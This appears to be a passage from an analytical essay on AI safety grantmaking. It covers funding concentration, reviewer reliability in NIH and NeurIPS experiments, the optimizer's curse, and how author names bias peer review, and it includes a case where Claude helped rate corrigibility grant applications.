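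The same problem makes it risky to apply these results to AI safety. Fortin and Currie also counted all of a researcher's papers, and Canadian universities were presumably paying most of the salaries. An independent AI safety group often has no university behind it, so its grants must cover salaries, rent and computing. The studies are a better guide to small grants that add to existing support, such as a grant for a professor's computing or for travel by someone who already has a job.

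More recent work suggests that research money is badly divided, but doesn't show that it should be divided more evenly. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of research money. They used these answers to infer how productive each professor expected to be. By this measure, professors at the 90th percentile within a broad field were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th.

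They estimate that dividing the same money and time better could raise total output by about 160%. They treat this as an upper bound because it rests on hypothetical choices and on professors' beliefs about themselves. They also cannot separate ability from the advantages of past success. But if differences between researchers are anywhere near that large, finding the right people matters more than giving everyone a similar amount. The result supports both funding more newcomers to discover who is good and giving a lot to those who prove to be good.

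The NIH has proposed limiting each researcher to a fixed number of grants, perhaps four, three or even two, according to Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?*. The agency cites diminishing returns and hopes to see more ideas explored. Large laboratories would have to cut projects, and R&D World expects pressure on salaries at some medical centres. A cap also ignores quality, since a limit of two would deny a third grant to an outstanding researcher just as it would to a mediocre one.

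### When larger grants make sense

All of these studies count outputs that are easy to count, such as papers, which may be a poor guide to the value of AI safety work. A group that persuades a government to test models for dangerous abilities, or one that finds a serious flaw in a company's safeguards, may do far more good than can be seen from its publications. This weakens the case for spreading money but doesn't reverse it. To justify concentration, the uncounted benefits would have to grow faster with funding than the counted ones, and nobody has shown that for AI safety.

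Fixed costs are a more concrete objection. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, which would be hard to build from small grants, and notes that small groups may lack the critical mass of people for a breakthrough. Suppose that a kind of AI safety research needs $2 million for computing and core staff before it produces anything, and that the good it does then grows with the square root of the remaining money. A funder has $10 million and several equally good groups to choose from:

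| Number of groups | Money for each | Total good done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | 2.8 |
| 2 | $5m | 3.5 |
| 3 | $3.3m | 3.5 |
| 4 | $2.5m | 2.8 |
| 5 | $2m | 0 |

Because of the fixed cost, the funder should choose two or three groups and turn down others that are just as good. This concentrates the money more than an even split would, but less than backing a single leader. Without the fixed cost, the total would keep rising with every group the funder added.

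Whether a small grant is enough depends on the work. One salary is enough to start theory or policy writing, but not experiments on large models. Small teams could run those experiments without large grants of their own if they had access to shared computing. In October 2026, Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which would help if small teams can use it.

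Big established groups may also gain less from extra funding than their quality suggests. Aagaard and colleagues describe a study of twelve Scandinavian "centres of excellence" in which already successful groups benefited less from the extra money and status than less recognised groups did. Another study, in Japan, found that such centres raised output in four of eight fields. Both studies concern universities, but a centre of excellence is more like a leading AI safety organisation than a professor with a $20,000 grant is.

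### What more funders would cost

Having several independent funders gives harmful proposals, as well as good ones, more chances of approval. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It matters in AI safety because some projects could publicise dangerous methods or turn politicians against regulation, and one funder's refusal may not stop such a project if another funder pays for it.

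Funders can share information about possible harm and still judge benefits separately. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's operating company invited nine outside organisations, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was disputed. According to Manifund, the panel can't approve or veto grants. The company invited the panel after a round in which it didn't process some of the grants its evaluators had recommended, and some evaluators objected.

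That dispute also shows why a common veto would be risky. The company doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, but people who think the public is far too calm may disagree about which campaigns do that. If every funder adopted one definition of harm, they would all make the same mistakes. A shared warning system makes most sense for dangers that people with different politics would recognise, such as publishing instructions for a biological weapon.

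Having many funders also takes up applicants' time. If five funders each required the 20 hours that Coefficient's main investigation typically takes, a group would spend 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. This hardly matters to a group raising $5 million, but for someone seeking $50,000 who values their time at $50 an hour, those hours are worth a tenth of the grant. Some of that time is useful, since writing a proposal can improve a plan. One survey also found that scientists who spent more time raising money didn't spend significantly less time on research.

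Common applications can save much of that effort. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the former Long-Term Future Fund, so one form can reach several sets of judges. But the judges stay independent only if they read the proposal before they learn what the others thought of it. Sharing earlier verdicts with the application would save more time, but judges would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

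### Who will judge the new money

Far more money may be on its way from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company could be worth more than $1 trillion. A listing would make it much easier for employees to sell shares. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and each reportedly holds just over 1.8% of the company. At $1 trillion, their pledges would come to about $100 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient plans to give to work on catastrophic risks in 2026.

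It is very uncertain whether this money will reach AI safety. The pledges aren't legally binding, share prices could fall, and the founders may prefer other causes. Expected funding has disappeared before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund briefly made a great deal of money available, and some people changed careers because of it, but the funding vanished when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

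If the money does arrive, it could greatly reduce funder concentration without adding many people who evaluate proposals. New donors rarely have time to investigate grants, and existing grantmakers are the best prepared to help them. If fifty donors followed one adviser's list, the Herfindahl index would fall, but they would all repeat that adviser's mistakes. Coefficient said in 2025 that it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and it designs a custom portfolio for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. In October 2026 it appointed a managing director to expand this service. Longview Philanthropy offers similar advice to people giving at least $1 million a year.

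Some of these donors will probably choose their own grantees. Anthropic's researchers know the technical work well and could spot good proposals that a busy programme officer would miss. But they share an employer and a financial interest in its success, so they may make the same mistakes as one another, even if Coefficient makes different ones. Critics expect them to favour technical research over campaigns to restrain AI companies. Astralis, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, will at least remain independent of this group.

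Most of the employees' money will probably follow existing advisers' recommendations for the first few years, because building a new team of grantmakers takes longer than donating. Donors would do more to widen the range of people judging proposals by giving budgets to people outside those advisers' circles, or by paying new advisers to work independently.

The OpenAI Foundation is more clearly a new judge. It has its own AI resilience team under Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and doesn't depend on Coefficient for money or decisions. But it had publicly named only three members of that team by November 2026, and one of them works on biological threats. It also recruits from the same small pool, having hired Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. For now, a group that Coefficient has turned down has no way to apply to the foundation for AI safety funding.

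## How well reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones

The case for concentration depends on funders recognising the best proposals in advance, but nobody seems to have properly tested whether they can in AI safety. In other fields, researchers have given the same proposals or papers to several reviewers and compared their verdicts. Reviewers appear to be reasonably good at spotting weak work but poor at ranking the rest.

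### Reliability

Two proposals can get different scores because one is better, or because one had a harsher reviewer. If quality has variance *T* and a reviewer's noise has variance *E*, one reviewer's reliability (the share of the variation that reflects real differences) is *r* = *T*/(*T*+*E*). Averaging *n* reviewers divides the noise by *n* if they err independently, so the reliability of the average is

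*nr*/(1 + (*n*−1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.25, three reviewers reach a reliability of 0.5 and nine reach 0.75.

Nobody can observe true quality, so researchers estimate reliability from how closely reviewers agree. But reviewers also agree when they make the same mistake, so a panel whose members all overrate elegant theory could be very consistent and still choose badly. The correlation between scores and true quality is therefore at most the square root of the measured reliability, or 0.5 if reliability is 0.25.

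### Several reviewers, one proposal

In the best-known experiment on grant reviewers, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues reproduced the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Reviewers of the same application did not agree on its quality, either in their scores or in their written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

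Reviewers disagreed partly because they used the scoring scale differently. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the investigators as saying that each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A funder could correct for this by comparing each score with the same reviewer's other scores, but that would not fix the disagreement in the critiques, where reviewers found different strengths and weaknesses in the same application.

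The result is weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems, because the sample contained no bad proposals. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that the NIH had funded all of the applications, some straight away and the rest after revision. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, falls when proposals are similar in quality, even if reviewers are just as careful. Suppose quality and noise have equal variance across all applicants, so that reliability is 0.5. If the standard deviation of quality is half as large in a selected group and the noise is unchanged, the variance of quality is a quarter as large, and reliability drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

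A larger experiment included rejected proposals, and agreement was still low. It had 412 scientists each act as a main reviewer for three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had been funded. For overall impact, the score that counts most in NIH decisions, three reviewers together had a reliability of about 0.2. By the formula above, a single reviewer's reliability would be about 0.08, and reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. Few AI safety funders could find twelve qualified people to read each application.

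Discussion among reviewers doesn't necessarily make their judgments more reliable. Pier (2017) examined how conversation in NIH panel meetings may contribute to low reliability. Biocompare reports that in earlier work by the same group, discussion amplified the disagreements between panels. Even when a panel reaches a confident consensus, other equally qualified panels might therefore have reached different verdicts.

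In 2025, one critic of the major AI safety funders complained that they applied no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. Written criteria might make decisions easier to explain and check, but NIH reviewers disagreed with one another despite having an official scoring rubric.

### Two committees at one conference

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its own reviewing. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, they would have rejected about three-quarters. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and the organisers again concluded that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran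 the process a second time.

The committees agreed more than the reviewers in the NIH experiments did, perhaps because they were judging finished papers and many of the submissions were weak. The organisers of the 2021 experiment warned that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, and AI safety calls accept a much smaller share of applications.

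Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Review scores did not correlate with citations seven years later among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, many of which had since appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

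If grantmakers have the same strengths and weaknesses, they can justify rejecting most applications, but not giving one accepted application ten times as much money as another.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so some researchers have compared scores with what the funded projects produced. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer high-impact publications. Better scores still predicted better results after Li and Agha controlled for the investigator's publications, earlier grants and institution, so reviewers were picking up something that wasn't in the investigator's CV.

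Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers placed in the top 20%, and found that scores within this group poorly predicted which grants would be productive. They also cite an analysis of 18,959 NIH applications, which found that reviewer bias may have influenced as many as a quarter of funding decisions.

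The two papers' findings differ mainly because they address different questions. Li and Agha tested whether better-scored grants do better on average. With so many grants, even a weak tendency shows up clearly. Fang and colleagues tested whether scores can identify the productive grants among those near the top, where the range of scores is narrow and luck matters a lot. The second question is closer to the one funders face now, since NIH success rates are often as low as about 10%. Neither paper could show how the rejected proposals would have turned out.

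Even Li and Agha's more favourable result would justify only moderate concentration. A proposal that scored one standard deviation better than another would be expected to get about 1.18 times as many citations. If citations measured the good done, and returns grew with the square root of funding, the better proposal should get about 1.4 times as much money. A gap of two standard deviations would justify about 1.9 times as much.

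These studies may underestimate how well reviewers predict a project's value, because citations measure value badly and noise in the measured results weakens the correlation with reviewers' scores. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the good a project really does, but only half the variation in measured results reflects that good, the observed correlation will be about 0.35 (0.5 times the square root of 0.5).

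### Selection in AI safety calls

AI safety funders have published a lot about how many applications they receive but little about how well their reviewers agree. In the grantmaking.ai round of July 2026, which funded 33 of 581 applications, reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, according to Manifund. Manifund doesn't report how many of the 33 were among the 91, but at least 58 endorsed proposals got nothing from the round. Funding all 91 at the average grant of $30,303 would have cost about $2.8 million, nearly three times the budget.

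The three reviewers were Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) said they would try to make all decisions by 28 July and gave Leech's own wish list, which included critiques, evaluations and "weird maybe-cool ideas". Someone with different tastes might reasonably have endorsed other projects.

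A commenter suggested collecting reviewers' first opinions privately, to see whether they were following early comments or familiar names. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. If the reviewers agreed, it would be hard to tell whether they had reached the same judgement independently. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has a similar difficulty. Its *Our grantmaking process* describes how one investigator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers read that assessment before adding their own scores, so they can repeat its mistakes as well as correct them. The fund approves the grant if the average score exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

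Other calls are about as selective as grantmaking.ai's:

| Call | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round, 2026 | over 100 | 8 | under 8% |
| UK AI Security Institute, AI resilience | over 300 | 20 | under 7% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 (many causes) | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |

Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that many of the 612 unsuccessful applicants had great ideas. Some missed out because the evaluators couldn't study their proposals in enough depth, and others because there wasn't enough money. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that most of the rejected proposals were bad, or even that the funder thought they were.

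The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project also seems to have had more good applications than money. Its 60 or so grants average about £450,000, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* gives the usual range as £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI said its contribution didn't influence the selection and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. If OpenAI's description is right, those projects had already passed review and lacked only funding.

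Lack of time limits how well reviewers can assess proposals. Zvi Mowshowitz has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) writes that he spent well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on heuristics. His experience suggests that the best-known evaluators in the field often make quick judgements, even if they could judge proposals better with more time.

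### One grantmaker's second thoughts

The nearest thing to a reliability test in AI safety comes from the Corrigibility Research Fund, a very small fund run by Max Harms. It pays for research on making AI systems willing to accept correction. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), Harms says he read more than 100 applications and rated about 75% as not promising, 15% as promising and 10% as very promising. He then asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess 93 of them separately, using a draft of his guidelines.

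Harms and Claude gave the same rating 73% of the time. Harms points out that rating every application "not promising" would have matched his ratings more often. In 21% of cases, one of them thought the application was at least promising and the other did not. If each had approved applications at random but at the same rates, they would have split on about 37%, so their agreement was only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. Neither rated an application "very promising" when the other rated it "not promising".

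Harms then reread the applications on which he and Claude had disagreed, and in nearly two-thirds of those cases he came round to Claude's view. He had initially approved about a quarter of all applications. On rereading, he withdrew more than a third of those approvals and approved a few applications he had first rejected. Harms has worked on alignment for years and knows this topic unusually well, but his first reading did not reliably predict his considered opinion.

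This is weak evidence about reliability in general. Claude worked from Harms's guidelines and could see some of his replies to applicants, which would have increased agreement. Harms may also have deferred to a well-argued case that was wrong. But the exercise took only about 13 hours, or roughly eight minutes per application, and he was doing something else for much of that time.

Harms also found that AI-written applications made judging harder. Polished prose used to be some evidence of skill and effort, but now it may mean only that the applicant used AI. He counts obvious AI writing against an application, though he regrets that this hurts brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a compelling application. If written proposals become less informative, reviewers will probably rely more on interviews, past work and reputation.

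### How funded projects turned out

A 2021 review of early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund gives a rough idea of how often AI safety grantmakers' expectations have come true. The researcher Nuño Sempere looked at 23 grants the fund had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that 11 had gone at least as well as expected and 6 had fallen short, and he was too unsure about the other 6 to say. This looks respectable for a fund that backed individuals and unproven projects, but the review covered only applicants who got money. A fund that chose at random from a strong group of applicants could have had the same success rate.

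A small contest on Manifund tested foresight more directly. Investors bought stakes in forecasting projects, and judges later put a dollar value on what each project had achieved. In *Austin's Scores*, Austin recalls his first impressions of the three projects that accounted for almost all the value. He had liked OPTIC, but he had thought Manifolio was too geeky to get finished, and Base Rate Times had looked like a scam to him. He thought investors, himself included, were "not very" good at picking the winners.

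The investors did better as a group. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one participant calculated that outside investors had put in about $26,000 for $21,000 to $31,000 worth of impact. So the total they paid was reasonable, even though they didn't know which projects would be worth the money. That would be a reason for a funder to make many small bets.

The judges weren't sure about the winners either. Austin could imagine changing any of his valuations by a factor of two, and noticed that the money and time spent on a project influenced him. The participant who calculated the total return thought another judge's $50,000 valuation of an unfinished tool was absurd. If judges can't agree on what a finished project achieved, even a perfect forecast would look poor.

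Grants are still hard to judge after a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* includes a grant for a campaign to bring approval voting to Seattle. The proposal lost, but voters narrowly passed a reform that the city council had put forward to compete with it. Alexander isn't sure whether to call this a success. Another grant paid for a survey on trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It led to a published paper, but he can't tell whether the paper will change anyone's mind. A third team abandoned software for drug trials and moved to AI safety. Scoring these grants against their original proposals would give different results from scoring the people who received them.

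Forecasts made now could eventually provide better evidence. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* estimates the chance that particular projects will achieve specific results if funded. One of its tests requires someone to take a costly, documented action explicitly based on the project's new work. Useful research could fail this test, but the test doesn't depend on whether the project later raises more money.

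### What noise does to selection

Selection can still do a lot of good at a reliability of only 0.2 or 0.5 when there are many applicants. Suppose that the quality of 581 applications follows a bell curve, reviewers make no shared mistakes, and a funder picks the 33 applications with the highest scores. The table shows the average quality of those 33, in standard deviations above the average application.

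| Reliability of scores | Correlation with quality | Average quality of the 33 | How many of the true best 33 get chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8 or 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Even with a reliability of 0.25, careful review gets half of the possible gain over choosing at random, so the experiments don't support the view that a lottery among all applications would work just as well. But the funder would still miss about three-quarters of the best 33 proposals, and many applicants just as good as the winners would get nothing. The average quality of the funded proposals could be impressive even if luck largely determined which ones were chosen.

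Suppose two panels agree about as well as the NeurIPS committees did, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.55 between their judgements. If each picks 33 of the same 581 applications, only about 10 will be on both lists. At the conference, which accepts a much larger share of submissions, about half of the accepted papers would be the same. High selectivity therefore makes winning weaker evidence of merit than it seems, especially for the next funder who reads about it on a CV.

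### What noise does to the division of money

Noise in reviewers' scores matters more for deciding how much to give each winner than for deciding who wins. If all the scores are equally noisy, the proposal with the highest score is still most likely to be the best. But the funder should expect its true quality to be closer to average than its score.

Under the earlier assumption of bell curves on a logarithmic scale, if the reliability is *R*, a funder should expect a proposal that appears *k* times as good as another to be *k*^*R* times as good. Putting this into the earlier allocation rule, where *a* describes how slowly returns diminish, gives a warranted money ratio of

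*k*^(*R*/(1−*a*)).

In the earlier example, one project looked three times as good as each of nine others. With *a* = 0.5, a reliability of 0.5 cut the warranted funding ratio from nine to three. At the reliability of 0.2 found for three NIH reviewers, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and the leading project's share of the money falls to 15%.

Slowly diminishing returns can still justify a large lead. At *a* = 0.8 and a reliability of 0.2, the leader should get three times as much as each of the others. But a ratio of 20 to one is justified only if the gap in quality is enormous, returns barely diminish, or reviewers judge quality much more accurately than the NIH's do.

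Coefficient Giving's staff investigate applicants at length and often know their earlier work, so their judgements may be much more reliable than a reviewer's reading of a single document. Hits-based funders would add that they expect low agreement among reviewers, because the best idea may look brilliant to one informed person and silly to two others. They could be right, but they would still need to show that the enthusiast's picks turn out better. There is no published record of a major AI safety funder having two teams investigate the same applicants separately and comparing the results.

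Reliability also differs between applicants. If a familiar group and an unfamiliar one both look three times as good as average, but the funder's estimates have a reliability of 0.8 for the familiar group and 0.2 for the other, then at *a* = 0.5 the familiar group should get nearly four times as much money, even without favouritism. This supports concentration, but only while the funder knows so little about the unfamiliar group. Spending a few hours learning more about that group might be worth more than making another good grant to the familiar one.

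How much to correct an extraordinary score also depends on whether quality and reviewers' errors follow bell curves. If a few projects are hundreds of times better than the rest and reviewers' errors are modest, an extraordinary score probably reflects an extraordinary project and needs little correction. If quality varies modestly but reviewers occasionally overrate a proposal by a lot, the score is mostly error. People who expect a few projects to produce most of the value tend to assume the first case. We can't tell from the reliability studies which case is right, because they mostly measured ordinary proposals and used scales with a top score.

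### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the proposal with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment even if the estimates aren't biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten proposals would each do 10 units of good, and a funder's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 14.6. The funder who picks that proposal gets 10 and may wrongly blame the project for the shortfall.

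Real differences between proposals reduce this overestimate but don't eliminate it. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 3, the proposal that looks best out of ten will have an average estimate of 16.5 and an average true value of 13.3. Searching through 100 proposals is worthwhile because it raises the average true value of the apparent best to 15.3, but it also raises the average estimate to 20.6, so the overestimate grows from about 3.3 to 5.3. A funder who searches hard for outstanding proposals should therefore trust its highest estimates least.

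Funders can correct for noisy estimates by moving each one towards the average before deciding how much to give, and moving it further when the evidence is weak. This is hard in practice because funders rarely know how noisy their own judgements are. They may already do some of this instinctively when they discount a pitch that sounds too good.

Funders that start small and scale up the best performers face the curse again at renewal. The grantee with the best results out of a hundred in their first year was probably lucky as well as good. If one year of results has a reliability of 0.3, a group that appears three times as good as its peers should get about 1.9 times their funding under the square-root rule. If it still looks three times as good after three years, and each year's luck is independent, reliability rises to about 0.56 and the group should get 3.4 times its peers' funding. But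 if the first renewal has already multiplied the group's budget tenfold, its results over the next two years will reflect the larger budget, and the funder will find it harder to learn whether the first year was luck.

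## How much a known name adds to the same piece of work

Reviewers who can't judge a proposal reliably from its text have a reason to look at who wrote it. To measure how much the name matters, researchers keep the work the same and change only whether readers see the name. Comparing the success rates of famous and unknown authors wouldn't isolate the name's effect, because famous authors may write better proposals.

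### When reviewers see a name

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's name affects peer review in finance. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel economics prize in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers couldn't look it up.

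The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author. If they saw an author's name, it was only on the manuscript, so the name could not have influenced who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Showing reviewers Smith's name instead of no name roughly tripled the odds that they would recommend something better than rejection, while showing them Inoua's name halved those odds. Reviewers who saw Smith's name even gave higher ratings to the figures and tables. They had little to gain by flattering him, since he never learned who they were.

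The study used one paper and an extreme contrast between its two authors, Smith with 54,000 citations and Inoua with 42. The penalty for being unknown shrank when the invitation named Inoua, because the people who agreed to review the paper were more lenient. Their recommendations were not significantly worse than those of reviewers who saw no name, but Smith's advantage remained.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference in which a randomly chosen half of the reviewers could see authors' names. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half. For papers of similar quality, seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63. A top university multiplied them by 1.58, and a top company, such as Google or Microsoft, by 2.10. At these rates, a paper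 that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a positive recommendation would have about a 35% chance with a famous author or top university, and 41% with a top company.

Names shifted approval towards well-known authors and institutions without making reviewers more generous overall, since average scores were about the same in both halves.

The random split of reviewers makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Reviewers could say which papers they wanted, so those who saw names may have picked famous authors whose work they already liked. Tomkins and colleagues also measured quality by the scores of the two reviewers who saw no names, and the scores of two such reviewers had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors' papers were better in ways those two missed, the other reviewers may have liked the content, and the estimated effect of the name would be too large.

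Earlier studies that Tomkins and colleagues reviewed found even larger effects for famous authors, multiplying the odds by about three to five. But the best-known example is weaker evidence than it looks. Two psychologists resubmitted twelve published papers, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. Editors and reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. Nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison, and reviewers disagree so often that the journals might have rejected several of them anyway.

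An author's institution seems to matter less consistently than personal fame. When an economics journal randomly hid or showed authors' identities on 1,498 papers, this made no significant difference for authors at top institutions. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) varied the author's country and university on abstracts rated by 4,147 scientists in six disciplines, and found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. An applicant's university may therefore matter less than whether a reviewer has heard of the applicant.

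Visible names can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are, because some of their agreement may come from a shared opinion of the author. Information Matters' *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022) describes a study in which hiding names reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped, but increased disagreement between reviewers of the same paper.

### Getting noticed

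An author's name can affect what happens to a piece of work before anyone reads it closely. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, used to announce each new proposal by email. It received about 80 new or revised manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages each. From 1999, busy clerks sometimes replaced authors' names in these emails with "et al.", mostly during the rush before a meeting.

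Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used this habit as a natural experiment. Some of the missing names belonged to people who had chaired a working group, a position roughly equivalent to editing a journal. Proposals from the busy periods tended to do worse whoever wrote them, so they compared the effect of hiding a chair's name with the effect of hiding other names. Their simplest model implies these publication rates for proposals that authors submitted on their own initiative:

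| Authors | Names in the email | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No chair | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| At least one chair | 15.5% | 3.9% |

Having a chair as an author gave a proposal an advantage of 10 percentage points when the email named the chair, but only 3.4 points when it didn't. About two-thirds of the advantage therefore came from the name in the email, even though it was also on the first page of the proposal. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), estimates the share at up to three-quarters.

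The estimate depends on very few publications. Clerks hid a chair's name on only 127 of these proposals, and 3.9% of those, about five, were published. Two more would have reduced the name's share of the advantage to about half. But Simcoe and Waguespack again found that names accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage when they measured status by how many proposals the authors had already published, which varies more than whether one of them had been a chair.

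The name appears to have helped mainly by attracting attention. When the email left out a chair's name, people discussed the proposal on fewer mailing lists. Hiding names made no difference to publication among 1,326 proposals that working groups had taken on, often after commissioning them. The groups had reason to read those proposals whoever wrote them, and almost half were published.

Attention can also improve the work. Published proposals had usually been revised several times, often in response to comments, so an author whose name attracts comments has more chances to fix mistakes. Help from a grantmaker can improve an AI safety proposal in the same way.

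Well-known names also attracted more attention from reviewers. Among researchers who answered the finance journal's invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named no author. At the computer science conference, reviewers who saw authors' names volunteered for 22% fewer papers and were more likely to choose those from top universities and companies.

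Fame can also change how people treat finished work. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research funder, had appointed as investigators. They matched 3,636 papers from before the appointments with papers by other scientists from the same journals and years, with similar citation records up to the appointment. The appointment is a major honour that also brings a large research budget, but the money can't improve papers already in print, so any extra citations to the investigators' papers afterwards would reflect their new status.

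The winners' papers got more citations, but the effect was small and brief. MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* reports a 12% increase. In the 2012 working paper, however, a 12% figure comes from comparing papers written after the appointments, and the researchers say the effect shrinks when they control for the quality of individual papers. The increase for papers already in print may therefore be below 12%.

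According to MIT News, the effect was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals and was stronger in new areas of research. Azoulay said the appointment "doesn't add a lot" for a paper in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*. Scientists who were less established before the appointment also gained more.

This comparison probably understates how much becoming famous would help an unknown scientist. The control group had all won early-career prizes, so the study compared very prominent scientists with fairly prominent ones. The researchers could also match only about half of the winners' earlier papers.

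The prize and internet-standards studies both suggest that a name matters most when readers have little else to go on. In AI safety, this would apply when a programme officer decides whom to call, or when three reviewers have 581 applications to assess. Names should matter less after weeks of investigation, but only applicants who get a call reach that stage.

Nobody seems to have sent AI safety funders the same proposal under different names, so the size of a known name's effect on them is unknown. It could be larger than in journals, because a journal reviewer can check a finished argument, while a funder has to guess whether a team will carry out a plan. For the same reason, funders may be right to give the name more weight.

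### How much weight a name deserves

None of these experiments shows that readers were wrong to take names into account. A reviewer's reading is noisy, so the best estimate of a proposal's quality combines that reading with what the reviewer expected beforehand. If a single reading has a reliability of 0.38, it should get 38% of the weight and the expectation 62%. If famous authors' papers are on average half a standard deviation better than other people's, the name should raise the reviewer's estimate by about 0.3 standard deviations, even after a fair reading.

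Simcoe and Waguespack tried to test whether people in the internet-standards community gave names too much weight. They reasoned that if chairs had an easier path to publication, some of their weaker proposals would get through, and their published work would be cited less. Other internet-standards documents cited the chairs' work more, though the people who wrote them may have been favouring prominent colleagues. Citations from US patents, whose authors had less reason to flatter anyone in the community, showed no clear difference, and the results for academic articles were inconclusive. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that names had been a useful guide to quality.

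This test could easily miss favouritism. Chairs' proposals could be excellent on average even if the weakest accepted ones were worse than the best rejected ones. Chairs' proposals may also have improved because they received more comments, so equally good publications don't show that the authors began with equally good ideas.

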